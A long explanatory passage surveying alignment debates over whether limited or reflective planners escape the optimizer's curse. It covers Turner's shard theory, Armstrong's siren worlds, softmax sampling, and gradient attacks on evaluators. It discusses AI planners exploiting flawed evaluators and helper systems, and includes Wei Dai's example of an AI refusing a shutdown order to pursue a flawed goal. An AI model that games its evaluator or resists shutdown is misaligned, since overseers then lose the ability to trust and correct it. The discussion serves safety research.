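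He thinks theorists missed this because a standard exercise in the field is to design an "unreflective" diamond maximizer, which has unlimited computing power and no need to think about its own thinking. Leaving out reflection was supposed to make the exercise easier. If real agents avoid the worst of the optimizer's curse by reflecting, then the simplified agent still faces the curse but lacks their way of avoiding the worst of it.

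However, Russell and Subramanian warned that deciding what to think about can take longer than solving the original problem, and an agent that examined every possible way of thinking would still be searching exhaustively, but over ways of thinking instead of plans. So a reflective planner must make most choices about what to think about by habit and use explicit prediction only for the few that matter.

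### Motives that don't have to be perfect

A critic might say that the diamond-maker's idea of a diamond is still an evaluator with errors in it. Turner's answer depends on shard theory, an account of motives he developed with Quintin Pope. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that forms through experience and activates in certain situations. A person who values candy might have thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy on seeing it, making candy a goal when hungry and when a plan would allow getting it, and salivating on hearing the word "candy". If the salivation rule vanished, the person would still like candy and go and get some.

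On this account, the idea of maximizing the value a person places on candy makes little sense. The rules steer the person's planning, but the brain may contain no number that rises with the amount of candy. Turner expects that if a neuroscientist searched for the input that made the relevant neurons fire hardest, the search would find something strange that has little to do with candy, even though the person sincerely likes candy. The person's own planning doesn't run that search, so the strange input does no harm.

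Turner gives a darker example of how someone can manage a flaw in their motives. A man is kind to his wife everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes violently angry. If he knows this about himself and doesn't start out in that house, his motives everywhere else will lead him to stay away from it and try to fix the problem.

The example works because the man knows the address, which makes the danger easy to recognize from outside. Someone else gave Turner a harder case, in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that surgery could make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate on his brain. The friend can't do it safely, and the boy dies. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims that such an agent isn't trying to find plans that fool it, but that doesn't establish how often it will come across one anyway. Turner and Rohin Shah had a long exchange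 about whether this difference in aim matters as much as Turner thinks.

Turner also wrote an imaginary argument with Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher known for his pessimism. The imagined Soares suspects that the hard part of the problem has been hidden rather than solved. He says that an AI that keeps improving itself will in effect consider more and more options, which should bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that leads it to delude itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds. The imagined Soares replies that the AI now has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner accepts this but expects the AI to have advantages that human designers lack.

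This reply depends on how good the AI's foresight is. In the calculation above, a planner that went from 1,000 plans to 10,000 would lose 0.3 on average, because about one search in a hundred would end in disaster. It could easily complete fifty searches without a disaster and see only that its plans were getting better. To foresee the danger, it would need some theory of its own errors, since its experience up to that point would give it reason to continue.

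### A planner in a few lines of code

Turner also sketched a program for an agent like value-child, with diamonds in place of hard work. The agent has a world model, which predicts what a plan would lead to, and a "diamond shard", which rates the predicted result. It starts with the empty plan of doing nothing and records that plan's rating. The world model then suggests five changes to the plan. The agent evaluates each change in turn and keeps it if the rating goes up. It repeats this until no suggestion raises the rating, and then carries out the plan.

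Forty rounds would involve at most 200 changed plans. Like the man selling his house in Simon's example, the agent accepts the first option that is good enough. But for this agent, "good enough" means better than its current plan, so its standard rises each time it accepts a new one.

The agent can reflect on how it plans because a plan may consist of more planning. Turner writes in notes on the code that the agent might arrive at a plan to look for diamonds nearby, or a plan to run a different search on a certain class of plans, such as research into better ways of making diamonds. Suppose one of the five suggestions is to list every possible plan and follow the one with the highest rating. A good world model would predict that the agent would then follow a plan that had fooled it and get few diamonds, so the agent would reject the suggestion. If another suggestion is to spend a week studying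 how to run the diamond press at a lower temperature, the model may predict more diamonds, in which case the agent will accept it.

Turner wrote that the code leaves a lot out and that he had no satisfying version yet. A real agent of this kind would reason and update at the same time, while the program alternates between them. The printed code also contains an error. The line that should predict the results of the changed plan predicts those of the old one, so, taken literally, the code could not count any change as an improvement.

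Even with the slip corrected, the program has no separate defense against adversarial plans. It accepts a change because a rating went up. If the world model suggests a change that the diamond shard overrates, and fails to foresee the trouble, the agent will adopt the change and build on it in the next round. If the agent tends to overrate a certain kind of change, it can accumulate forty such mistakes over forty rounds. The program surprised Shah because it looked to him like an ordinary planner pursuing a high score.

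So nearly everything depends on how the agent comes up with its five suggested changes, a step the code covers in a single line. If the suggestions resemble what a sensible engineer would think of, the agent will seldom have to judge anything bizarre. The sketch doesn't explain where such suggestions come from.

### How people narrow their options

Turner's main evidence that reflective planners can work is that people are reflective planners and get a great deal done without scoring every plan. Psychological studies of how people leave options out only partly fit his account.

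Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had volunteers plan routes through a maze with six positions. Each position offered two moves, and each move won or lost a fixed number of points. A move could win 140 or 20 points, lose 20, or bring a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the volunteer's group. The volunteers planned up to eight moves ahead, which allows 256 routes, too many for most people to work through in their heads.

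When a route they were considering ran into a large loss, the volunteers tended to stop there and ignore everything beyond it. Cutting off branches this way saves a lot of effort, since doing it at the first move removes 128 of the 256 routes. But the volunteers also did it when it was clearly a mistake. A route that loses 70 points and then wins 140 leaves the player 70 points ahead, but someone who stops at the loss never considers the gain. An ordinary dislike of losing points did not fully explain this tendency, which was stronger in volunteers with more symptoms of low mood, though these fell short of a clinical disorder.

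Huys and colleagues call this pruning "Pavlovian", meaning that the large loss triggers it as a reflex. The volunteers recoiled from something unpleasant along the way, which is rather different from what value-child does when he walks away from his friends. He predicts where a line of thought will take him. A reflex that cuts off whatever looks bad at first also offers no protection from an adversarial plan, which by definition looks good.

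A large loss can only put people off a plan they have already begun to consider, and they never consider most possible actions. *How We Know What Not To Think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences on which actions come to mind, and concluded that people by default think of actions that are both likely and generally valuable. Someone whose bus doesn't arrive may think of walking, calling a taxi or phoning ahead to say they'll be late. They probably won't think of stealing a bicycle, and they certainly won't think of the millions of pointless movements they could make.

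This is closer to what Turner needs. If the options that come to mind are those that have generally served people well, the strangest plans, which an evaluator is most likely to misjudge, will rarely come up. But an option that is valuable in general may be wrong for an unusual situation, and the best option may be one that is normally a bad idea and so never occurs to anyone. Such a filter also relies on past experience, so it would give less guidance to a machine with abilities that nobody has had before.

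Neither line of research tests whether people avoid being fooled. The volunteers in the maze experiment had learned what each move was worth, so a wide search could not turn up a misleading score. The experiment measured how people save effort and what they lose by it. People may well leave options out because thinking takes effort, with safety as a side effect. If so, a machine that can think with little effort would not have that reason to keep its searches small, and would have to limit them for the reason Turner and Foster give.

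### Improving an evaluator without a perfect one to copy

A reflective planner is supposed to know that its evaluator makes mistakes, and it may want to improve the evaluator so that it can safely search more widely. When one commenter described wanting to do this, Vivek Hebbar asked, "Improve it with respect to what?" If an agent's evaluation is its only standard, then the plan with the highest score is the best plan, and it makes no sense for the agent to worry that the score is too high.

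Hebbar proposed that the agent is loyal to an idealized standard, and that its evaluator is an attempt to approximate that standard. Suppose the agent considers the plan of searching widely and doing whatever its evaluator rates highest. The evaluator can reason that, given how it works, some plans it would rate highly must be bad by the ideal standard. It therefore gives the search plan a low rating, and the agent doesn't carry it out. The agent is also willing to replace its evaluator with one it believes comes closer to the ideal.

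This makes the reflective argument consistent, since the evaluator now has something to be wrong about. The commenter found the idea tempting but couldn't say what the ideal was. One candidate is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The commenter had first read about it on a blog, and wondered what they could have been approximating before then. They might also decide later that it was a bad idea, and a fixed ideal doesn't explain how anyone could come to reject it.

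The commenter believed in adversarial plans because they had done things they later regretted and had watched other people fall for propaganda and crazy ideas. They tried to improve their judgment by looking for patterns in these mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas, studying philosophy and talking to selected people. Like the commenter, Turner saw no need for an ideal standard. In his view, all of a person's motives, including the higher-level ones, are the little rules of shard theory, and value-child will work on his judgment if he predicts that he will learn more by doing so.

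Foster offered a simpler standard. An agent can judge a plan in foresight, by estimating how good it will be, and in hindsight, by determining how good it was. A plan fools the agent if the agent rates it much higher in foresight than it will in hindsight. For example, an investor may find out that a strategy was far more likely to lose the client's money than it had seemed, or someone may let a friend talk them into trying coffee and find it disgusting. In both cases the agent can learn from the gap between the two judgments without knowing anything about an ideal standard.

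An agent can also measure this gap for a method of planning. It can compare plans it made in a hurry with plans it considered overnight, or plans it thought of itself with plans a salesman suggested, and see which group disappointed it more. A reflective planner needs such evidence to decide which parts of the search space to avoid.

An agent's judgment in hindsight can also be wrong. A person persuaded by a clever speech to join a cult may be delighted with the decision a year later, because the cult has changed the judgment they would have used to condemn it. A diamond-maker whose idea of a diamond is slightly wrong will be satisfied with a warehouse full of the wrong crystals. Foster's standard catches errors that the agent would come to regret, which may not be the ones its designers worry about. The agent must also still be around to regret them. Value-child never gets to compare how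 good the brain surgery sounded with how it turned out, so he would have to learn to distrust such plans from mistakes that he survived.

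## The view that a limited search rarely meets dangerous plans

A planner may not need to understand its own weaknesses to avoid adversarial plans. If such plans are rare enough, a planner that considers only a few options will seldom come across one. This argument is simpler than Turner and Foster's, since it applies even to a planner that never thinks about its own thinking. Stuart Armstrong made an early version of it in his 2014 essay.

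### Worlds that pass inspection

Armstrong imagined an evil superintelligence whose only job is to design future worlds and explain how to bring them about. People inspect each design, and if they approve of it, that world becomes real. The AI has to be honest at every step, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It will therefore design what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides enormous suffering in details they never check. A world is far more complicated than any set of tests, so there are many places to hide the suffering.

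If such a world is possible, a search through all possible worlds would find it without any help from the AI. Armstrong thought truly good worlds might be more common, because a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it, but he saw another danger in what he called marketing worlds. A marketing world ranks first because it happens to appeal to the inspectors more than any other possible world, and it may be terrible in every other way. It contains no deliberately hidden evil, and nobody has to have built it.

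Armstrong compared two superintelligences to show why something can look good without being good. One has happy people who lead their own lives, and the other has puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything. If an inspector scores both groups on a scale that the superintelligences know about, the puppets will probably win, because their owner can choose everything they do to raise the score. Adding more checks doesn't help much, since the search will favor worlds that pass them all.

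Armstrong advised searching less hard. The best of a thousand random worlds would almost certainly not be a siren or marketing world, but it probably wouldn't be very good either, and he guessed that finding good worlds would take at least a trillion random worlds. He also suggested listing 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter for humanity's future, such as whether to switch on each of 25 AIs. The combinations of answers give about 33.5 million possible worlds, which are much more likely to include a good one than the same number of random worlds. But none of the AIs can be one that maximizes the inspectors' approval, because that AI would carry out the dangerous search itself.

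### A search that is large enough and small enough

An example from the comments on Armstrong's essay shows how a search could be both useful and safe. Suppose that 1 world in 10^100 is acceptable and 1 in 10^120 is a trap, meaning a siren or marketing world, and that a trap always outscores every acceptable world. Random draws then give these results:

| Worlds drawn | Acceptable worlds, on average | Chance of at least one trap |
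|---|---|---|
| 10^100 | 1 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 10^102 | 100 | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10^110 | 10^10 | 1 in 10^10 |
| 10^120 | 10^20 | 63% |

A planner that draws 10^110 worlds gets about ten billion acceptable ones and almost certainly no trap. One that draws 10^120 has far more acceptable worlds to choose from but will probably end up with a trap.

This works only because traps are much rarer than acceptable worlds. For a 99% chance of finding an acceptable world and at most a 1% chance of meeting a trap, acceptable worlds must be about 460 times as common as traps. If the two are equally common, no search size meets both conditions.

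A smaller search is less dangerous because it is less likely to include a trap. The planner takes the world with the highest score, so it would choose a single trap over ten billion acceptable worlds. One reader objected that searching less can't improve the odds, because the example has one trap for every 10^20 acceptable worlds and a random sample of any size has the same ratio on average. A typical world that passes inspection is indeed just as likely to be a trap in a small search as in a large one, but the planner picks the highest-scoring world, not a typical one.

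The objection does lead to a better method, which is to take the first world that passes. A commenter called Lumifer proposed it, and Armstrong adopted it. Simon's house seller does the same with offers. With this method, the chance of ending up with a trap is 1 in 10^20 however long the search lasts, compared with 1 in 10^10 for a planner that takes the best of 10^110 worlds. The drawback is that the planner settles for an acceptable world and doesn't look for a better one.

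Taking the first world that passes becomes less safe as the planner raises its threshold. If only 1 sound world in 10^119 passes, about 1 in 11 passing worlds is a trap, because the traps still pass. If only 1 sound world in 10^121 passes, 10 in 11 are traps. One reader found it counterintuitive that asking for a better world could make a horrific one more likely. Another was horrified by the whole approach, which seemed to them like pursuing the wrong goal less effectively, and someone answered that nobody has the right goal available.

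The reader who objected about proportions also asked why the top-scoring world should be worse than a random acceptable one. If score and true worth are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the top-scoring world will be as good as the others on average. Armstrong answered that achieving a high score uses up resources. If people want apples and the search maximizes bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. This answer applies mainly to plans that can redirect a large share of the world's resources.

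### How the risk grows with each draw

If a fraction e of all plans are traps, one random draw avoids them with probability 1 − e, and n independent draws all avoid them with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance of meeting at least one trap is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^n.

For e = 10^-6, this gives a 0.01% chance at 100 draws and a 63% chance at a million, the figures used earlier for the reflective planner. When the chance is small, it is roughly n times e, so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles it.

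In a related discussion, one commenter measured search in bits. Each bit doubles the number of candidates, so picking the best of 10,000 samples uses about 13 bits, and Armstrong's 25 decisions use 25. Finding a trap that occurs once in a million candidates takes about 20 bits. The commenter reasoned that if finding a trap takes a certain number of bits, a planner can safely use slightly fewer. But a planner that uses one bit fewer still has a 39% chance of meeting a trap, and it must use about seven bits fewer to get that chance below 1%.

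The commenter also noted that a planner can run such a search more than once, which makes it more useful. But each search adds risk. A planner that considers 100 plans before each decision has only a 0.01% chance of meeting a trap each time. After 10,000 decisions it has considered a million plans, and the chance that it has met at least one trap is back up to 63%. A small search therefore protects a person making one big decision far better than it protects a program that makes decisions all day for years.

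The formula assumes that the draws are independent, but they often aren't. If a generator proposes 100 slight variations on each idea, a million plans contain only about 10,000 separate ideas. If the variations on an idea are either all traps or all sound, the chance of meeting a trap falls from 63% to about 1%. But a search that uses the scores of earlier plans to decide where to look next may find a trap much sooner than the formula predicts.

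The reflective planner's choice of search depended on knowing e, and a small e is hard to measure. If 10,000 random plans include no traps, one can be 95% confident only that e is below about 3 in 10,000. If e were that high, a search of 10,000 plans would meet a trap 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that a search has at most a 1% risk of meeting a trap, someone would have to check about 300 times as many random plans as the search will consider and find no traps.

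Wu and Hilton (2025) study a version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimate how often a language model will produce a particular word or part of a word across a range of inputs. The obvious method is to try many inputs and count. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which covers the same work, the Alignment Research Center asks for methods that still give an answer when the event is too rare to show up in such a count. One intended use involves a "catastrophe detector", which identifies whether a model's proposed action would do large-scale harm. A planner trying to estimate e may have no such detector. Traps look good to its evaluator, so it needs a better evaluator even to count the traps in a sample.

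### Drawing from plausible plans

If acceptable worlds are as rare as 1 in 10^100, no real computer will ever draw one at random. A small search is useful only if good plans are fairly common among the candidates, so the planner needs a generator that produces sensible plans far more often than chance would. If one in ten of the generator's plans is acceptable, fifty draws will include at least one acceptable plan 99.5% of the time. The chance that those draws include a trap will stay below 1% as long as fewer than about one in 5,000 of the generator's plans are traps.

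Charles Foster argued that planners of this kind differ from argmax planners in more than the size of the search. He wrote that sampling from a learned generator and searching for the highest-scoring input are different programs that produce very different results. Another commenter compared human planning to an image generator, saying that people combine a sense of what is plausible with a test of whether the plan would work. Without the sense of plausibility, the highest-scoring plan would be nonsense, or something like a plan to make a plan to make a plan.

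Suppose a program scores how much an image looks like a face but is easy to fool. A search over all possible images would find patterns that score extremely high and look nothing like a face. A more limited search could draw 10,000 images from a generator trained on photographs of faces and keep the five with the highest scores. One participant in the discussion bet that all five would still be faces, because the generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture. The other participant agreed, but pointed out that 10,000 images is a small search and that a larger one might not be as safe.

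A different reply to Foster was that sampling is a kind of maximizing after all. Let p(x) be the probability that the generator proposes plan x, and U(x) the plan's score. Instead of choosing one plan, imagine choosing a whole probability distribution q over plans. The aim is to make the average score high without moving too far from the generator, which means maximizing

(average of U(x) under q) − T · KL(q, p).

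KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when q and p are the same, and it grows as q favors plans that the generator rarely proposes. The number T sets how much this costs. Now define

q*(x) = p(x) · exp(U(x)/T) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the quantity to be maximized gives

T · log Z − T · KL(q, q*).

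The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second reduces the total least when q equals q*. So the best distribution gives each plan a probability proportional to p(x)exp(U(x)/T). Keeping only the generator's plans that pass a test is an extreme case, in which every passing plan has the same score and every failing plan scores minus infinity.

Foster accepted the gist of this but not the conclusion. The formula describes the best distribution over plans. It doesn't show that a single plan drawn from it is the best plan by any standard.

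A biased coin shows how large this difference can be. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But more than 10^28 sequences have 60 heads, so 100 tosses will almost certainly give roughly 60 heads rather than 100.

Another commenter made the same point with GPT-3, an early large language model. Suppose someone wants a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of a word). They could have GPT-3 write five essays and keep the one that another program rates most positive, or they could search all possible essays for the one with the best combination of positivity and probability. The commenter expected the first method to produce a reasonable essay and the second to produce "good good good good" repeated throughout. There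 are so many natural essays that each has a tiny probability, and a repetitive one can be more probable than any of them, like the run of 100 heads.

The line between sampling and maximizing is less clear than these examples suggest. A program can draw an exact sample from q* by adding a suitable random number to U(x)/T + log p(x) for every plan and picking the plan with the highest total. As one commenter noted, any procedure can be described as a search for the option with the highest score, if the score is 1 for whatever the procedure produces and 0 for everything else. We can't tell from either description how often the procedure will pick a trap.

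If a planner draws n plans from the generator and takes the one with the highest score, its chance of picking a trap is at most n times the generator's chance of proposing one. This limit holds however high the trap scores. If the planner samples from q* instead, a higher score makes the trap more likely to be picked, and the limit no longer applies. The safety Foster describes therefore comes from the generator rarely proposing traps and the planner drawing few plans, and sampling from q* can remove it.

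How the generator is built also matters. One commenter compared the idea to a quantilizer, a design that picks at random from the better-scoring part of a distribution of ordinary plans, and warned that updating the generator on whatever has worked could bring back the original problem. If the planner judges what worked with the same faulty evaluator, the generator will slowly learn to propose plans that the evaluator wrongly rates highly. A generator that imitates people also makes only some traps rare. It will seldom suggest covering a blackboard with hypnotic scribbles, but it may well suggest a pyramid scheme, because people have written about many of them.

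### Choosing with some randomness

Another argument concerns how a planner chooses among plans it has already scored. A commenter, apparently Jacob Cannell, wrote that nobody will build a useful AI on argmax, because errors in prediction compound as a planner looks further ahead, so picking the highest estimate mostly selects for noise. The commenter thought that handling uncertainty properly leads to something closer to softmax, which picks each plan with probability proportional to exp(U(x)/T), where T is the temperature. When T is high, the choice is almost random, and as T approaches zero, softmax turns into argmax. Softmax is the same formula as q*, with every plan given an equal base probability.

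The commenter also expected planners that face this much uncertainty to try to keep their options open, whatever their goals are. Elsewhere Cannell gives the example of a cat that sees a dog across the room and runs toward the middle, partly because from there it can jump onto either the table or the couch. If all planners behave like this over long horizons, a small mistake in a planner's goal should matter less the further ahead the planner looks.

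Wei Dai asked which of the usual arguments about AI risk would fail if planners used softmax. Suppose an AI with a flawed goal expects to achieve far more of it by staying on than by obeying an order to shut down. If staying on scores 10T higher, softmax will choose it 99.995% of the time. The commenter answered that this example assumes the designers have already failed, and that softmax undermines a more specific argument, that AIs need argmax to compete and that argmax is inherently unsafe. Wei Dai didn't see why the same argument wouldn't work with softmax in place of argmax. A preference for keeping options open doesn't help here either, since an AI that has shut down has no options left.

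The same calculation applies to a rare trap. Suppose that a trap has a base probability of one in a million and that all other plans have the same score. The formula then gives these results:

| Trap's score advantage | Chance of picking the trap |
|---|---|
| 5T | 0.015% |
| 10T | 2.2% |
| 13.8T | 50% |
| 20T | 99.8% |

The trap dominates once its advantage exceeds about 13.8T, because exp(13.8) is about a million. Making the trap ten times as rare raises this threshold by only 2.3T. A single trap among 10^20 equally likely plans needs an advantage of only 46T to dominate. If the evaluator's errors can be very large, rarity and randomness together give little protection.

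These figures assume that the planner can sample from the formula, which may take a lot of searching. *Sampling as search* (Flamich, 2026) describes a standard method called rejection sampling. The program draws a plan from the base distribution and accepts or rejects it at random, with better odds for plans that the formula favors, and repeats this until it accepts one. When the trap has an advantage of 20T, the program accepts an ordinary plan only about twice in a billion draws, so it usually keeps going until it draws the trap, which takes about a million draws on average. A planner that has to stop after 100 draws will probably not have accepted anything, so the limit on draws, rather than softmax, keeps it away from the trap.

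One commenter pointed out that a planner can sample from the formula without drawing all those plans if its model of the world has a suitable structure. For example, suppose each plan has twenty steps with ten possible actions at each step, and its score is a sum of 19 terms, each depending on two neighboring steps. A program can then work out the exact probabilities from 19 tables of 100 numbers each, without listing the 10^20 plans. It needs very little computing power, but it is as likely to pick the trap as a program that went through every plan.

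Raising the temperature makes softmax safer, but the planner then chooses worse plans. In the reflective planner's example, the best of 100 plans was worth 2.5 on average, and softmax over all the sound plans matches that average at T = 0.4. If a trap is as rare as in that example, the planner that takes the best of 100 picks it at most 0.01% of the time, whatever its score. Softmax at T = 0.4 picks the trap about as rarely if it scores 3, but about half the time if it scores 6.8 and almost always if it scores 10.

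Randomness makes more sense when what is being chosen can be divided. Gavin, in *we can do better than argmax*, criticizes the habit of estimating the merits of perhaps 50 charitable causes and giving massive resources to the top one, and prefers a smoother allocation. A donor who spreads money around loses only part of it if one estimate is badly wrong. A planner that must carry out a single plan can't hedge this way.

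Softmax also treats reliable and unreliable scores alike. In the earlier example, one plan scored 5 but was worth 0.5 on average because its score was so unreliable, and the other scored 3 and was worth 1.5 on average. With T = 1, softmax picks the worse plan 88% of the time. If the planner first corrects the scores with Bayes' rule, softmax picks the better plan 73% of the time, and argmax picks it every time.

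## The view that limited planners keep the problem

When Turner proposed closing off large parts of the plan space, Wei Dai asked whether the agent would still run an argmax over the rest. If so, it might find an adversarial plan there. Wei Dai added that people already plan in the limited way Turner recommends, but still fall for scams and invent or join cults fairly often.

Turner thought it misleading to call limited planning a "restricted argmax". He said he usually considers at most three plans, and asked how many anyone considers for a trip to the store. In his account, comparing plans is only a small part of his thinking. He relies mostly on his sense of what might succeed, his habits of thought and his quick judgments about what to think about next. He said that anyone who describes all this as "argmax" will miss the chance to study how the thinking works.

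Wei Dai's description is accurate, since a person who picks the best of three plans does maximize over three plans. Turner is also right that the description leaves out how the person came up with those plans, and the critics think much of the danger arises at that step.

### Where the three plans come from

Rohin Shah argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make a planner any safer. Some process picked those plans out of an enormous number of possibilities, and their safety depends on what it picked them for. Suppose a recruiter chooses three people from 10,000 applicants for a company to interview. If the recruiter is easily impressed by invented qualifications, all three may be frauds, however carefully the company compares them.

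Shah considered several reasons why a short list of plans might be safe. The plans might closely resemble ones that people or machines have already tried. Shah thought this would make a real difference for a while, but that the original problem would return when people eventually wanted new kinds of plans. The plans might come from a safe part of the plan space, but someone would have to say which part that is and why the generator stays inside it. Or the agent's good values might produce the plans, but then those values have to be right. To show how they could be wrong, Shah imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

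The last possibility was that nothing selects the plans very strongly. Shah took this to mean that the agent isn't very capable, so that proposing such an agent is a version of the advice not to build powerful AI. A capable agent's plans achieve things that almost no other plans would, so some part of the agent must strongly favor them. If that part aims at something slightly different from what people want, the agent will carry out bad plans, however many it compares.

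Turner found this kind of argument vague and thought it proved too much. He wanted a step-by-step account of what happens inside the agent. Shah asked him to name a false claim that the argument would prove.

In a related discussion, another commenter described a mechanism of the sort Turner wanted. Many learning programs have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which is an evaluator. During training, the critic's scores adjust the actor so that it chooses more of what the critic rates highly. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, training will push the actor especially hard toward obtaining them. If the actor is later in a room with a bucket of blue paint, and is flexible enough, it may start painting diamonds blue. It might consider only one plan before doing so, because the selection took place during training.

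The commenter's opponent replied that an actor learns only from situations it has been in. If it never made counterfeit money during training, the critic's high rating of counterfeit money never affected it, so it has no particular tendency to make any. This is a good reason to expect a trained generator to be safer than an argmax planner. The generator will learn the critic's common errors, such as overrating blue, but will miss most of the strange ones that only an exhaustive search would find.

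But the commenter doubted that the actor would miss all the dangerous errors. The actor is an imperfect copy of the critic's preferences, and the critic is an imperfect copy of people's preferences. It would take remarkable luck for these two sets of mistakes to cancel out. Any planner that leaves plans out to save time has the same problem, because the plans it skips may not be the adversarial ones. Someone who could identify the adversarial plans to exclude them would already be "half way to solving alignment".

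*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises a similar concern about practical proposals for making AI safe. Many of them use a helper system to train or check the main one, as the critic trains the actor. The essay rates each proposal by the ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the helper's mistakes. It rates many of the proposals as high-risk and none as risk-free, though the ratings are subjective.

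### A hundred evaluations, 95 trillion plans

A planner that draws 100 plans at random is very unlikely to find an adversarial plan that occurs once in a trillion. But most planners use the scores of earlier plans to decide what to try next, and in favorable conditions this can lead them to an extremely rare plan after very few evaluations.

Suppose that 20 factories stand along the city's river, and that the planning program has five options for each. It can install a filter, for example, or shorten the working day, or move the waste pipe to just below the last monitoring station. This gives 5^20 plans, or about 95 trillion. Suppose also that each factory contributes its own amount to the predicted readings, whatever the other factories do. A plan's score is then a sum,

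S(p) = s₁(a₁) + s₂(a₂) + … + s₂₀(a₂₀),

where a₁ is the option chosen for factory 1, and so on.

The program can start from any plan and try all five options for factory 1 while leaving the other 19 factories alone. It keeps the option with the best score, then does the same for each remaining factory. After 100 evaluations, it has found the highest-scoring of all 95 trillion plans. This works because the score is a sum over factories, so the best option for one factory doesn't depend on the others.

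If moving the pipe gets the best score at every factory, the program will move all 20 pipes. A random plan would move only four on average, and 100 random plans would have about one chance in a trillion of including the plan that moves all 20. The program is a limited planner by any ordinary standard, but it chooses the same plan as an argmax planner.

This illustration depends on the scores adding up. Suppose instead that an adversarial plan fools the evaluator only when all 20 parts are exactly right, and that a plan with 19 right scores no better than one with none. Then the scores wouldn't guide the program's search, and it could find the plan only by luck. The evaluator that rewarded only one exact way of chewing gum was like this. Many real problems fall in between. When the parts affect one another, a program that changes one part at a time may get stuck on a plan that no single change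 improves, even though changing two parts together would.

A guided search is therefore much better at finding errors that build up gradually than errors that appear all at once. If a speech becomes slightly more persuasive with every flattering sentence, a planner can improve it sentence by sentence. It would have much more trouble finding a hypnotic message that has no effect until the last word is in place. The same method finds good plans quickly. If the evaluator measured the whole river correctly, the program would use its 100 evaluations to find the plan that gives the city the cleanest river available.

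The diamond-maker in Turner's sketch also improves its plan step by step, keeping any change that raises the plan's rating. How closely it resembles the river program depends on which changes its world model generates.

A guided search can exploit a mistake without any intention to do harm. In *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* (2023), a forum discussion, one participant described a person who runs a role-playing game with home-made rules and looks forward to epic battles. The players notice that the alchemy rules let them combine bread, garlic and a weak healing potion into an enormous explosion that kills every enemy, including the final boss. They bear the organizer no ill will and are only trying hard to win under the rules.

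Another participant applied the idea to a common design for AI agents. One network suggests promising actions, a second predicts their results, and a value network scores the resulting situations. The agent looks ahead through a branching tree of possible actions and takes the one whose outcome scores best. The participant argued that the first two networks together in effect search for situations that the value network overrates. They couldn't think of a design that avoided this and could still exceed human performance, and asked readers to propose one. A reply repeated the case for reflective planners: the planning part doesn't run by itself, and an agent with any insight into its own planning would have no reason to use it that way.

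### Small steps in the worst direction

Some plans consist of numbers that can change a little at a time, such as how much money to spend on each of thousands of projects. Suppose a plan x is a list of d numbers, and that near this plan the evaluator's error is linear:

error(x + u) = error(x) + g · u.

Here u is a small change to the plan, and g is the gradient, which lists how fast the error grows as each number in the plan increases. A step of length r in the direction of g increases the error by r|g|, while a step of the same length in a random direction changes it by r|g| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and g.

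When there are many numbers, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to g. The average of cos θ is zero, and its typical size is 1/√d. A step along the gradient therefore reduces the error by about √d times as much as a typical random step changes it, or 100 times as much for 10,000 numbers. Half of all random steps reduce the error, but only about one in 10^23 reduces it by even a tenth as much as the gradient step does.

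Finding the gradient often takes little computation. If the evaluator is a neural network, a standard calculation gives all 10,000 entries in roughly the time of a few evaluations. Otherwise, the planner can change one number at a time and see how the score changes, which takes about 10,000 evaluations.

Researchers found this effect in the early 2010s in image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Moderate random noise usually didn't stop the classifiers from naming the object correctly. But a much smaller change that pushed every pixel in the worst direction could make them give a wrong answer with high confidence, even though the picture looked the same to a person. A 224-by-224-pixel color picture contains about 150,000 numbers, so in the linear example a directed change would have about 390 times the effect of a random one.

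Researchers have since made classifiers harder to fool, mainly by training them on such pictures, but haven't removed the weakness. AI Safety Book's *Robustness*, a section of an online textbook, lists these "adversarial examples" among the attacks that AI systems are vulnerable to. Brains may have a similar weakness. One participant in the forum discussion cited research suggesting that networks trained in this way may already be as robust as the corresponding biological networks. If that is right, people's vision may be reliable partly because nobody can calculate which change to what they see would mislead them most. A planner that can calculate its own evaluator's gradient wouldn't have this protection.

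The calculation for the linear example also has limits. A straight line describes the error only near the starting plan, so a long step may gain less than the calculated amount. Plans made up of separate choices, such as whether to hire someone, have no gradient. If a generator can vary a plan in only 25 ways, the advantage of a directed step falls from 100 times to 5 times.

The planner also can't separate the error from the plan's true worth, because it follows the gradient of the score, which combines the two. Suppose worth and error rise equally steeply but in perpendicular directions. A step along the score's gradient then achieves 71% of the largest gain in worth possible for a step of that length, and 71% of the largest gain in error. The plan becomes more overrated but also better. The step makes the plan worse only if the changes that raise the error also lower the worth, and the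 error grows steeply enough to outweigh that loss in the score. Armstrong's argument that a world with the most possible bananas would have no apples describes such a conflict.

### Scams, cults and grant proposals

Wei Dai's main evidence came from human cases such as scams and cults. Turner replied that in most such cases somebody else supplies the adversarial pressure. A swindler works on a story until victims believe it, so the victims don't find it by searching through their own plans. A machine that plans by itself would face less of this pressure.

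Wei Dai answered that many harmful religions, ideologies and philosophies seem to come from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. When Turner asked for something to read, Wei Dai pointed to the history of popular delusions and to Heaven's Gate, an American religious group. Its leader died with his followers in a mass suicide in 1997, which suggests he believed what he taught.

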